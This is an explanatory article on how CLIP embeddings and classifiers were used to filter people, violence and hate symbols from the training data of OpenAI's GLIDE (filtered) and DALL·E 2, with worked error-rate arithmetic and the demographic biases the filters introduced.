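# Using CLIP to filter violence and people out of text-to-image models, and the trade-offs of such filters

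## How CLIP is used as an image filter, and the errors a filter makes

Companies that build text-to-image models, which draw pictures from written descriptions, usually want to limit what the models draw. Since 2021, several have used CLIP, a model OpenAI released that January, to detect pictures of violence, weapons, nudity or people. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers, from which a computer can calculate how well a picture and a phrase match. A developer can use this calculation to remove unwanted pictures from a generator's training data or to block a finished picture before the user sees it. Both kinds of filter also remove some harmless pictures, and they remove pictures of some groups of people more often than pictures of others.

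### What a generator learns from captioned images

Text-to-image models learn from captioned images, often hundreds of millions of them from the web. Many are diffusion models, and *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes one of OpenAI's. During training, a program adds random noise to a real image in small steps until only noise is left. The model receives a noisy version of the image with its caption and predicts the added noise. Training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the user's text in place of the caption.

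A text-to-image model learns what guns look like from pictures whose captions mention them, so it learns little about guns if those pictures are removed. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, OpenAI's post about its second DALL·E generator, gives the reason for filtering as the risk that a model trained on graphic images would produce them on request and might occasionally produce them from an innocent prompt. Nichol and colleagues had already applied the same idea when they removed people, violence and hate symbols from the training data of the small GLIDE model they released.

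Removing images also changes the mix of those that remain. A generator tends to reproduce the mix in its training data, so if a filter removes more pictures of one group than of another, the generator will draw that group less often, even for prompts unrelated to violence.

### How CLIP compares an image with a text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They collected pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms, many of them common words from the English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term.

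CLIP has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each produces an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions. Images and texts share the same space, which makes it possible to compare a photograph with a sentence. The measure is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In two dimensions, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

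At the start of training, the arrows that represent images and texts point in arbitrary directions. The training program takes a batch of N image-text pairs and calculates the similarity of every image with every text. N of these combinations are real pairs and the other N² − N are wrong. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion wrong combinations. For each image, the program converts the similarities into probabilities over all the texts in the batch. The lower the probability of the right text, the larger the penalty. The program does the same for each text over all the images and averages the two penalties. Over many batches, the arrows of real pairs move closer together and those of wrong pairs move apart.

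CLIP therefore learns which texts tend to accompany which images on the web. This is close to learning what an image shows, but the difference causes problems when CLIP is used as a filter.

### Ways of filtering with CLIP

The easiest way to use CLIP as a filter is to search with it. A developer types "weapon", the text encoder turns the word into an embedding, and a program ranks every image in the dataset by its similarity to that embedding. Nobody has to label images first, but someone has to decide how far down the ranking the unwanted images reach. The wording of the search also matters. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP could not distinguish between the dog and the athlete when given only the word "boxer". Putting each label into the sentence "A photo of a …" raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, by 1.3 percentage points. A search for "shooting" would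 presumably be ambiguous in the same way.

A developer can also choose a fixed list of concepts, store their embeddings, and measure how close each new image is to each concept. Radford and colleagues classified images this way, choosing the closest label for each image, and reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. A filter also needs a cut-off, and removes images that are closer than that to any listed concept. The choice of cut-off can change which errors appear. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had CLIP assign occupations to photographs of members of Congress. When they kept only labels with a probability of at least 4%, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered the cut-off to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner"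 and "mobster" for men.

With labelled examples, a developer can train a probe, a small classifier that takes CLIP's embeddings as input while CLIP itself stays unchanged (or "frozen"). The simplest probe multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Only the weights need training, which takes little compute. Labelling the examples is often worth the effort. Radford and colleagues found that classifying with words alone did about as well, on average, as a probe trained on four labelled examples per category, but on most datasets it scored 10 to 25 percentage points lower than a probe trained on the full training set. Examples can also convey distinctions that are hard to put into a phrase, such as the difference between a photograph of surgery and one of gore.

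Developers combine these methods. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a public dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs and the NSFW classifier built for it. (NSFW, "not safe for work", usually means sexual content and sometimes violence.) The researchers collected most of the classifier's example images with keyword searches over CLIP embeddings, and the final classifier was a small neural network on top of CLIP. A second classifier on CLIP embeddings, Q16, tagged other disturbing content, such as weapons and violence.

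The last use, caption matching, removes images whose descriptions don't fit them. Web pages often attach useless descriptions to their images, so dataset builders embed each image and its description and discard the pair if their cosine similarity is too low. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) lists the cut-offs as 0.3 for the LAION-400M dataset, 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B, and, for the later benchmark DataComp, whatever value keeps the top 30% of pairs. This step removed about 90% of the 50 billion pairs that Schuhmann and colleagues started with.

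Caption matching checks only whether a description fits its image, so a violent photograph with an accurate description passes. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, found images of rape, pornography and racist slurs in LAION-400M after the filter had run. They also used CLIP to score two descriptions of a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, while a description of her as a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. A cut-off of 0.3 would therefore reject the accurate description and keep the sexist one. Birhane and colleagues chose this example to make a point, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur, but Hong and colleagues later measured the filter's effects on a large sample and found that it excludes some groups more than others.

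### Filtering before training and after drawing

A training-data filter removes images before the generator learns from them, while an output filter checks each generated image and blocks some before the user sees them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* similarly distinguishes improvements to the model itself from safeguards around it, such as ChatGPT's refusals to write certain image prompts.

The same CLIP probe could filter either training data or outputs, but its mistakes would have different consequences. If a training-data filter wrongly removes one picture, no user notices. If it wrongly removes many pictures of a subject, the generator may draw that subject badly or rarely, and fixing this takes more training. A wrong decision by an output filter annoys one user immediately, and the developer can change the setting the same day. However, an output filter leaves the generator's abilities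 intact, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the filter off, which is easier than teaching the model what it never learned.

Schuhmann and colleagues attached NSFW scores to the images in LAION-5B and mostly let whoever trained on them decide what to filter out. They warned that filtering by these scores would let some harmful images through and flag some harmless ones.

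### Counting a filter's errors

A filter that looks for unwanted content gives each image a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which an image goes. (Caption matching works the other way round, since there a low score is the bad one.) Two kinds of mistake are possible. A false negative is an image that should have gone and stayed. A false positive is a harmless image that the filter removed or blocked. The usual measures follow from counting them:

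- Recall is the share of all unwanted images that the filter catches.
- Precision is the share of removed images that were in fact unwanted.
- The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless images that the filter removes.

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse, but a filter for rare content can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision. In a hypothetical dataset of 100 million images, 1% are violent, which leaves 99 million harmless ones. A filter with 99% recall and a 4% false-positive rate would remove 0.99 million violent images and 3.96 million harmless ones. Its precision would be only 20%, because 0.99 million of the 4.95 million images it removed would be violent.

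The precision is poor almost entirely because violent images are rare. If 20% of the images were violent, the same filter would remove 19.8 million violent images and 3.2 million harmless ones, for a precision of 86%.

A stricter filter has a lower threshold, so it removes images on weaker evidence. The table shows how this might affect the original dataset. The middle row is the filter above, and the rates in all three rows are invented but plausible.

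| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Violent images kept | Harmless images removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 90% | 0.5% | 100,000 | 0.495 million | 65% |
| Middle | 99% | 4% | 10,000 | 3.96 million | 20% |
| Stricter | 99.9% | 10% | 1,000 | 9.9 million | 9% |

Moving from the middle row to the strictest one removes another 9,000 violent images and another 5.94 million harmless ones, or 660 harmless images for each violent one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage 9,000 violent images can do and on what the harmless ones depict. Losing the harmless images will hardly affect the generator if they are a random sample, but it will matter if most of them show women or hospitals.

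OpenAI chose strict filtering for DALL·E 2 because it reasoned that making a model forget something is much harder than teaching it more later. It removed about 5% of the dataset and acknowledged that most of those images did not break its rules. This was deliberate over-filtering, which means removing many harmless images in order to miss few harmful ones.

Published error rates can make a filter look better than it will be in use, because test sets usually contain a far higher share of unwanted images than the web does. Before switching to CLIP embeddings, Schuhmann and colleagues tested a different type of NSFW classifier on 1,000 images from each of five categories, three of them NSFW. It caught 96.45% of the NSFW images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the rest, so about 95% of the images it flagged were NSFW. In a dataset where 3% of the images were NSFW, roughly the share that LAION-5B's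 tags indicate, the same error rates would mean that only about 27% of the flagged images were NSFW.

False negatives are harder to count than false positives. A developer can estimate precision by looking through a sample of the removed images, but estimating recall requires finding the violent images that the filter missed. In the invented example, one in every 9,500 remaining images is violent.

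### CLIP's own associations

CLIP's errors probably don't fall on images at random, although the arithmetic above treats them as if they did. Radford and colleagues write that CLIP learned many social biases from its training data, which were unfiltered and uncurated image-text pairs from the internet. To look for such biases, they had CLIP choose a label for each of 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a dataset designed to balance race, gender and age. The labels included ordinary descriptions of people, three terms related to crime, and "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". CLIP gave 4.9% of the portraits one of the non-human labels. The rate was about 14% for portraits of Black people and under 8% for every other group.

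This test shows that the embeddings contain associations no developer would choose, and a probe can pick these up along with the useful ones. Because the labels were deliberately offensive, the test does not measure how often a violence filter would misjudge a picture of a Black person. The errors also depend heavily on the list of labels. In the same experiment, CLIP gave a crime-related or non-human label to 35% of the children aged three to nine. Agarwal and colleagues report that adding the label "child" reduced this to 4.3%. If a developer filters by a list of concepts, adding or omitting one word may change the error rate by a similar amount.

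OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP put every deployed use out of scope, commercial or not. It recommended against even limited uses such as image search without thorough testing on a fixed set of categories, and it warned that the training data was skewed towards richer countries and towards younger, male internet users. Birhane and colleagues argued that CLIP was therefore never meant for building a dataset like LAION-400M. Hong and colleagues went further, arguing that if a company puts a generator on the market, the filter that shaped its training data is also a deployed use. One could reply that the card was mainly meant to prevent untested use, and that a developer who measures a filter's errors on the relevant kinds of images has addressed much of that concern. OpenAI itself did not treat the card as ruling out such filters. It used a probe on a small CLIP model when it prepared the training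 data for DALL·E 2, a generator for the general public.

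## GLIDE (filtered): a model trained without people, weapons or hate symbols

OpenAI built filters of this kind before DALL·E 2. In December 2021 it presented GLIDE but did not release the main version. Instead, it publicly released GLIDE (filtered), a much smaller model, after trying to remove all people, violent objects and two hate symbols from its training images. Nichol and colleagues describe the filters in an appendix, in enough detail to follow each step and check how well their tests support their claims.

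### Why OpenAI released only a small model

The main GLIDE model has 3.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It draws images of 64 × 64 pixels, which a second model enlarges to 256 × 256. Human judges preferred GLIDE's pictures to those of the original DALL·E 87% of the time for realism and 69% for matching the caption. A user can also erase part of a photograph and type what should be there, and GLIDE fills the gap in matching light and style. Nichol and colleagues warned that releasing such a model without safeguards would let people with few skills make convincing disinformation and deepfakes.

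To help other researchers, OpenAI decided to publish a model's weights, the full set of its parameters, instead of offering access only through its own servers. Once people have the weights, the developer can no longer check their prompts, block their pictures or close their accounts, so filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards left.

OpenAI trained a separate model on filtered images, with 300 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of the large GLIDE model. The news site The Decoder reported that this version was freely available, that anyone could try it in an online notebook, and that it could not generate people. OpenAI meant it for research and advised against commercial use.

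The filtered model's smaller size was also a safeguard, though probably a weak one. Nichol and colleagues also trained a 300-million-parameter model on the large model's unfiltered data and had people compare the two models' pictures. Judging by the scores, people would find the large model's picture more realistic about 65% of the time and closer to the caption about 60% of the time. The small model would still win more than a third of these comparisons, so it could do much of the same harm, and most of the protection had to come from the filters.

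For the filtered model, OpenAI gathered several hundred million images from the internet, mostly different from those it had used for CLIP and DALL·E. Filtering left about 67 million image-text pairs.

### The people filter

A model that can't draw people is of little use for making deepfakes. Removing all pictures of people also spared OpenAI from separating the harmful ones from the harmless ones, a distinction that is much harder to define. The filter was meant to catch humans and human-like objects, presumably including statues and dolls.

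Nichol and colleagues first collected yes-or-no labels for several thousand images picked at random from the training set. Random sampling works here because people are so common in web images that a few thousand contain plenty of examples.

CLIP takes a square image as input, here 224 × 224 pixels, but most photographs are not square. The filter therefore shrinks each image until its shorter side is 224 pixels and takes three square crops along the longer side, one at each end and one in the middle, so that the crops include people at the edges. A photograph of 1,600 × 900 pixels shrinks to about 398 × 224, and the crops start at pixels 0, 87 and 174. They overlap and cover the whole picture. Gaps appear only if an image's longer side is more than three times its shorter side.

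The filter then averages the embeddings of the three crops, which gives one embedding per image, whatever the image's shape. This may be a drawback when a person is visible in only one crop, because that crop contributes only a third of the average. The filter could instead have scored each crop separately and used the highest score, although this would probably have removed more harmless images. Nichol and colleagues don't discuss this option.

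Nichol and colleagues found that the choice of CLIP model matters. Many versions of CLIP cut the image into square patches before processing it. The first version they tried, ViT-B/32, uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels, so it divides a crop into 7 × 7 = 49 patches. With this version, the filter missed some people who were in poor light or partly hidden behind objects. ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which makes 14 × 14 = 196 patches and preserves more detail. After the switch to ViT-B/16, the filter caught the people in all the cases where the researchers had seen it fail. But these cases had prompted the switch, so the result is only weak evidence about failures that nobody had noticed.

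The last step is the probe, a classifier called a support vector machine (SVM). It treats each embedding as a point in space and searches for the boundary that separates the two labelled groups with the most room on either side. The boundary's position depends on only some of the labelled examples, mostly those close to it, which are called support vectors.

In the simplest SVM the boundary is flat, like a sheet of paper between two clouds of points. This may be too crude for detecting people, who turn up in portraits, in crowds, in cartoons and as specks on a distant beach. Nichol and colleagues used an SVM with an RBF kernel (for "radial basis function"), which allows a curved boundary that can enclose several separate regions. A kernel is a measure of how alike two points are, and the RBF kernel is

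K(x, x′) = exp(−γ ‖x − x′‖²)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the points and γ is a positive number that sets how fast the similarity falls as the distance grows. The result is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for points far apart. To classify a new image x, the SVM compares it with every support vector xᵢ and computes

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 if the example shows people and −1 if it doesn't, and αᵢ is a weight the SVM learns for that example. The filter removes the image if f(x) is above zero. An image that lies near many examples with people gets a high score.

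The number b, called the bias, moves every score up or down by the same amount, so raising it has the same effect as lowering the threshold. The term has nothing to do with prejudice here. Suppose only two examples matter, both have a weight of 1, and γ is 1. A new image is at a distance of 1 from the example with people and 0.8 from the one without, so its similarities to them are 0.37 and 0.53. Without a bias, its score is 0.37 − 0.53 = −0.16 and the filter keeps it. With a bias of 0.2, the score is 0.04 and the filter removes it.

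Nichol and colleagues tuned the bias until the filter missed fewer than 1% of the images with people. They published no false-positive rate for this filter or the other two, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how many pictures without people, such as empty rooms or landscapes, this filter also removed.

The filters may have removed most of what they checked. OpenAI also released a version of CLIP trained on the 67 million pairs plus a filtered copy of CLIP's original dataset, about 137 million pairs in total. Apparently only about 70 million of CLIP's 400 million original pairs, or 17.5%, survived. This assumes that OpenAI used the same filters on both datasets and discarded little for other reasons. The filters for DALL·E 2, which left in ordinary pictures of people, removed about 5%. Many of the pictures removed here must have shown people, but the share could be 95% or 60%, and the difference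 would matter a lot to anyone who wanted to copy the method.

Nichol and colleagues wanted the filter to work for people of all demographic groups, which they say face detectors often fail to do. But they don't report error rates by skin tone, age or gender, so it isn't clear how well they succeeded.

### The filters for violent objects and hate symbols

To find images of violent objects, OpenAI used CLIP as a search engine, with words and phrases such as "weapon" and "violence". It collected a few hundred images that belonged in the category and a few hundred that didn't, then used them to train an SVM similar to the one for people. Labelling random images would have produced too few examples. If one image in a hundred showed a weapon, several thousand labels would yield only a few dozen.

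Nichol and colleagues then improved the filter with active learning. In each round, they picked images whose scores lay close to the SVM's decision boundary, labelled another few hundred of them and trained the SVM again. The SVM can barely classify such images, so labelling one usually improves it more than labelling an obvious landscape would. After several rounds, the researchers tuned the final bias to keep the miss rate below 1%, as before.

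The method can miss kinds of violent picture that the search never found. The first SVM may have scored such pictures far on the harmless side, in which case labelling only images near the boundary would never bring them up. If OpenAI measured the miss rate on images found this way, that rate would also cover only the kinds of violence that somebody had already thought of. OpenAI reused the approach for DALL·E 2 and added a step to look for missed images.

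The keyword search for hate symbols found very few relevant images. Nichol and colleagues took this as a sign that their data sources had already removed such content. But CLIP may have missed images that were there, and the appendix reports nothing that would rule this out.

The GLIDE team chose to filter two hate symbols, the swastika and the Confederate flag, which it describes as prevalent in America. It collected pictures of both with a search engine and trained a third SVM to detect them. Active learning supplied more harmless images that resembled the symbols, but found no further examples of the symbols. The miss rate of under 1% therefore applies to the search engine pictures, and it is hard to say how often the classifier misses symbols in the training data.

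Nichol and colleagues expected this filter to have a strong American and Western bias and thought other hate symbols probably remained in the data. OpenAI warned users that the model might be more prone to drawing those symbols. The filter may also have removed harmless images. The swastika is a religious symbol in Hinduism, Buddhism and Jainism, and Nichol and colleagues don't mention whether the filter kept pictures of temples that display it.

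### What a clean test on 1,024 images shows

To check the people filter, Nichol and colleagues ran it on a new batch of 1,024 images. They looked through all the images it had classified as free of people and found nobody. The filter for violent objects also missed nothing in a batch of this size. They don't report a similar test for hate symbols.

Even if a sample of the images that a filter keeps shows no people, others that it keeps might. A statistical rule called the rule of three puts an upper limit on their share. If a share p of the kept images show people, the chance that n randomly chosen ones show none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual practice is to rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n, which gives the rule its name.

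With n = 1,024, the upper limit is about 0.3%. For a dataset of 67 million images, that means up to about 200,000 could still have shown people. OpenAI did not publish this calculation, but it follows from the numbers it gave.

Even this limit is the best case, because Nichol and colleagues inspected only the images the filter had kept, and they don't say how many of the 1,024 those were. The table shows how the limit changes with the number kept. The last row uses the 17.5% estimated above.

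| Share of the batch kept | Images inspected | Largest plausible share with people | The same share of 67 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,024 | 0.3% | 200,000 |
| 50% | 512 | 0.6% | 390,000 |
| 17.5% | 179 | 1.7% | 1.1 million |

These are upper limits, and the true number may be far lower. They hold only if the batch was a random sample and the inspectors overlooked nobody. Even within these limits, the dataset could contain many people, although it was supposed to contain none.

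The test is more informative about the filter's miss rate, the share of pictures with people that it fails to catch. If half the batch showed people, a filter that missed 1% of them would have had less than a 1% chance of a perfect result. So the people filter probably did better than its target.

The same test is much weaker for violent objects because images of them are rare. If 1% of the batch, or about ten images, showed violent objects, a filter that missed a quarter of such images would still have passed about 6% of the time. If only 0.1% did, a filter that removed nothing would have passed more than a third of the time, because the batch would have contained no violent images. A better test would have used several hundred violent images that played no part in building the filter.

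PASS, a dataset that Yuki Asano and three colleagues published in 2021, suggests how many people can remain even after a more careful search. It contains about 1.44 million photographs chosen to exclude people, so that researchers can train vision models with fewer privacy concerns. Automatic detectors removed images of people, and human annotators then checked the rest, which would hardly be possible for hundreds of millions of photographs. TensorFlow's *pass*, a catalogue page for the dataset, lists two later corrections, which removed 472 images containing humans and another 131 containing humans or tattoos.

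That makes 603 known errors, or about one image in 2,400. If OpenAI's inspectors had drawn 1,024 images at random from the first release of PASS, they would have had about a 65% chance of finding none of the 603. At the same error rate, a dataset of 67 million images would contain about 28,000 that show people. An SVM alone probably did not do better than detectors and human checks together, although it may have if OpenAI accepted far more false positives.

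Larger datasets make the problem worse. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined a public dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs whose creators had used a face detector to blur faces. The paper estimates that the detector missed real faces in at least 100 million images, less than 1% of the dataset.

### What the model could and could not draw

Nichol and colleagues tested whether the model had learned to draw people from any pictures of them that remained, which is what matters for users. They red-teamed it with prompts designed to get around the filtering, and none produced a recognisable human. They don't report how many prompts they tried, but this is better evidence than the batch of 1,024 because it tests the outcome OpenAI cared about. If thousands of people did remain in the data, they were apparently too few or too varied for such a small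 model to learn from.

A generator can also copy a training picture, so a single photograph of a person that the filter missed could reappear. To check for copying, Nichol and colleagues generated images for 30,000 captions from the training data and used CLIP to measure how close each result was to the original image. They looked at the closest pairs and found no copies.

The filters gave limited protection. Pairing the filtered model with one trained on unfiltered data restored some of the ability that the filters had removed. The model could also still edit pictures, and the photographs users supply may well contain people. Nichol and colleagues said the potential misuse of editing needed more research.

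OpenAI also acknowledged that the model had learned less about anything that involves people. Photographs of weddings, surgery and football usually include people, so a filter that removes people also removes most pictures of these subjects. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) calls filtering out all people drastic, because the resulting model is far less general than any existing commercial or open one.

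The model still showed gender stereotypes after images of people were filtered out of its training data. When Nichol and colleagues prompted it with "toys for girls", it produced more pink toys and stuffed animals than for "toys for boys". Photographs of toys usually contain no people, so they pass the filter, along with captions that label the toys as for girls or for boys.

The prompt "a religious place" mostly produced buildings that looked like churches. The effect became stronger with classifier-free guidance, a common technique that makes pictures match their prompts more closely. At each step of drawing, the model predicts the noise in the image twice, once with the prompt and once without. The program then exaggerates the difference:

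ε̂ = ε(no prompt) + s · (ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt))

where ε is the predicted noise, ε̂ is the version the program uses, and s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 the formula gives back the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Suppose the model predicts 0.2 for a certain pixel without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At a scale of 3, which OpenAI used in this test, the program uses 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the words "religious place" push the picture a little towards a church, guidance triples the push at every step. Users can't easily avoid this by switching guidance off, because human judges rated unguided pictures from GLIDE models much lower.

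Nichol and colleagues write that for prompts like "a place of worship", GLIDE (filtered) often showed a stronger Western bias than an older public image generator. The filters may have contributed to this. Photographs of churches often show an empty building, and if photographs of other places of worship show worshippers more often, a people filter would remove more of those photographs. Nichol and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the bias could just as well come from the unfiltered collection.

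OpenAI published no benchmark scores for GLIDE (filtered). Most of its tests for the large model used captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and many of these captions mention people. A model that can't draw people would do badly on them even if it drew everything else well. OpenAI called evaluating such models an open problem.

One way around this is to ask only for objects. In *DIG In*, Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023) asked five image generators, including the public GLIDE model, for 27 kinds of object, such as bags, stoves and cars, sometimes adding the name of a region or country. They compared the results with photographs that residents of six world regions had taken of the same kinds of object. They measured whether each generated picture resembled real ones, how much of the variety in the real photographs the generated pictures covered, and whether the requested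 object was present.

GLIDE's pictures were realistic, but they lacked variety and often matched the prompt poorly. Naming a country instead of a region made the pictures from all the other models more varied. With GLIDE, it did so only for Africa and East Asia, and pictures of the other regions became less varied and less realistic. Hall and colleagues were not testing filtering, and GLIDE also differed from the other four models in design and training data, so its filters may have little to do with these results. The study does confirm that a model trained without pictures of people can still represent the world unevenly.

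### Missing content or a smaller dataset

The released model was also worse at drawing things unrelated to people or violence. It drew a recycling symbol and an orange triangle less faithfully than GLIDE (small), the unfiltered 300-million-parameter model. Both small models had trouble matching properties to objects and arranging several objects as the prompt described, so their size probably explains some of these failures. But GLIDE (small) was much better at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator.

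Filtering is only one possible reason why one model draws better hedgehogs than the other. The two models have the same size and settings, but their training data differ in at least three ways. GLIDE (small) was trained on the large model's data, and GLIDE (filtered) on images from the new collection. The filtered dataset was also smaller, and it lacked people, violent objects and two hate symbols.

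Nichol and colleagues suspected that the smaller dataset caused the poor triangles and recycling symbols, since they had not deliberately filtered out such images. This is plausible, but the hate-symbol filter could also have removed them by accident, because swastikas and recycling symbols are both bold geometric figures on plain backgrounds. Active learning should have reduced such errors, because it adds these harmless lookalikes to the filter's training examples. Without a false-positive rate, though, we cannot tell how many the filter still removed.

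OpenAI could have separated these causes by training a third 300-million-parameter model on 67 million images chosen at random from the new collection before filtering. The source, number of images and settings would be the same as for GLIDE (filtered), so any difference between the two models would come from what the filters removed. The paper reports no such experiment.

While working on DALL·E 2, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on a dataset before filtering and the other on the same dataset after filtering. The filters targeted graphic violence and sexual content and were not meant to remove people, but the filtered model generated fewer images of women.

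## DALL·E 2: filtering graphic violence and nudity, and the loss of images of women

OpenAI made this comparison while preparing DALL·E 2, which it opened to a small group of users in April 2022. Unlike GLIDE (filtered), DALL·E 2 was going to be a product, and users would expect it to draw people. OpenAI therefore left ordinary pictures of people in the training data and tried to remove only graphic violence and sexual content. It set separate rules for users to deal with faces.

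### Where DALL·E 2 uses CLIP

CLIP is part of DALL·E 2's image generator, a role separate from filtering. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) describe a two-stage system. A model called the prior turns the user's text into a CLIP image embedding, roughly a summary of what the picture should contain, and a second model, the decoder, draws a picture to match. The only details they give about the public version's training data are that it was larger than that of their research models and that OpenAI had filtered it for aesthetic quality and safety.

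OpenAI's post on pre-training mitigations describes the safety filters, but CLIP's part in them is not entirely clear. OpenAI writes that it reused the approach from GLIDE, in which an SVM classified CLIP embeddings, but it doesn't name the model behind the new filters. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* calls the classifier a neural network, which could reflect a change from GLIDE's SVM or just loose wording. OpenAI explicitly describes only one classifier as built on CLIP, a later one that it used to correct the filters' side effects.

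The filters probably used CLIP too, because OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of its classifier in a procedure that took minutes on many processors. This is much easier with a small classifier on precomputed embeddings than with a network that has to process the pixels each time.

### How OpenAI built the filters

OpenAI first wrote a specification, not included in the post, of the images it wanted to remove. Writing one is difficult because someone has to decide which images of injured bodies count as graphic violence. Examples include a boxer with a bloody nose, a painting of a crucifixion and a photograph of an operation. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that defining the content a filter should detect is challenging. The footnote was about text, but images are probably no easier.

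The team then gathered a few hundred positive and a few hundred negative examples for each category and improved the classifiers with active learning. For GLIDE, the researchers had labelled images close to the decision boundary, but for DALL·E 2, OpenAI used a different search for each kind of error.

To reduce false positives, OpenAI set the threshold so low that the classifier flagged nearly all the violent or sexual images along with many harmless ones. People then labelled the flagged images. If 1% of a million images are violent, and the low threshold catches all 10,000 of them together with 10% of the harmless ones, or 99,000, only about one flagged image in eleven is violent. The labellers mostly correct false alarms, and each correction gives the classifier an example of something harmless that it had confused with violence. They also see fewer disturbing pictures than they would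 with a more accurate setting. This is a benefit because, as the company's footnote says, the mental health of people who label toxic data is a challenge for the whole industry.

This search can't find violent images that the classifier misses, because nobody looks at the images it hasn't flagged. To reduce false negatives, OpenAI did the following:

1. It divided the labelled images into parts, trained a classifier on all the parts but one, and tested it on the part left out. It repeated this with many different divisions.
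2. It collected the violent or sexual images that these classifiers tended to pass as harmless.
3. It searched the hundreds of millions of unlabelled images for the ones that looked most like those misses.
4. People labelled what the search had found, and the new labels went into the next round of training.

Step 1 uses cross-validation because a classifier usually gets its own training examples right, so testing it on them would hide its weaknesses. In step 3, a program compared images in what OpenAI calls a perceptual feature space, where pictures that look alike lie close together. CLIP embeddings would work for this, although OpenAI doesn't say whether it used them.

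The search for lookalikes addresses a weakness of the GLIDE violence filter, which could miss violent pictures far from the decision boundary. The search can find such a picture, whatever its score, if it resembles something already labelled. A kind of violence that nobody had thought to include could still get through. OpenAI does not report recall for the finished filters, so it is hard to say how much the search helped.

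### Why OpenAI preferred to remove too much

For the final run over the whole dataset, OpenAI chose a threshold that favoured recall over precision. This was because adding something harmless that a model lacks is easier than removing something it has learned. The developer can add it by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on more data.

The filters removed roughly 5% of the images, and most of those did not break OpenAI's content rules, so precision was below 50%. Ramesh and colleagues trained their research models to generate pictures using about 250 million images, and the public version used more. Five per cent of 250 million is 12.5 million, so the filters probably removed more than six million harmless images.

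Losing that many images probably did little damage by itself. OpenAI also removed near-duplicates from the data, because its earlier models sometimes copied training images, and all the copied images had many near-duplicates. This removed almost a quarter of the dataset, several times as much as the safety filters did. When people compared a model trained on the reduced dataset with one trained on everything, they slightly preferred the pictures from the reduced one. A generator can evidently do without a large part of its data if the rest still covers the same subjects.

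OpenAI fine-tuned a filtered model and corrected much of its behaviour, which supports the claim that a model can learn more later. The post contains no experiment on forgetting, but the claim that a model can't easily forget what it has learned is plausible, because the parameters a generator uses to draw wounds are not all in one place and also help it draw healthy skin.

A practical weakness of the argument is that a developer can add missing pictures only after somebody notices they are missing, and a generator produces no warning when a subject was rare in its training data. OpenAI loosened the broad filters when it trained the next generator, DALL·E 3.

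Filtering before training is still common. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, a safety document for two of its 2026 image models, lists classifiers among the safeguards for training data. Anthropic has also used a classifier to remove harmful documents before training a language model from scratch.

### Guns and chief executives

OpenAI checked these filters by training two GLIDE models, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. Comparing these two is much more informative than comparing GLIDE (filtered) with GLIDE (small), whose training data came from different collections. If the filters removed about 5% of the data here too, the two datasets were also similar in size. The filtered model generally produced less graphic and explicit content when prompted for it.

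The post compares pictures from the unfiltered and filtered models for the prompt "military protest". According to OpenAI's caption, which Louis Bouchard quotes in *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2* (2022), the filtered model almost never drew guns. This is a strong effect for a filter aimed at graphic violence, since a picture of a soldier standing in a street with a rifle is not graphic. Perhaps the specification also covered weapons, as it did for GLIDE's filter. Or the classifier may have learned to treat guns as a sign of violence because so many of its violent examples contained them. In either case, a company that wants no violent pictures might welcome the lack of guns, but a user who needs to illustrate an article about a coup would not.

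The other comparison used the prompt "a ceo". The unfiltered model generated more men than women, which OpenAI attributed mostly to the training data. The filtered model generated almost exclusively men. OpenAI gives no counts for either model.

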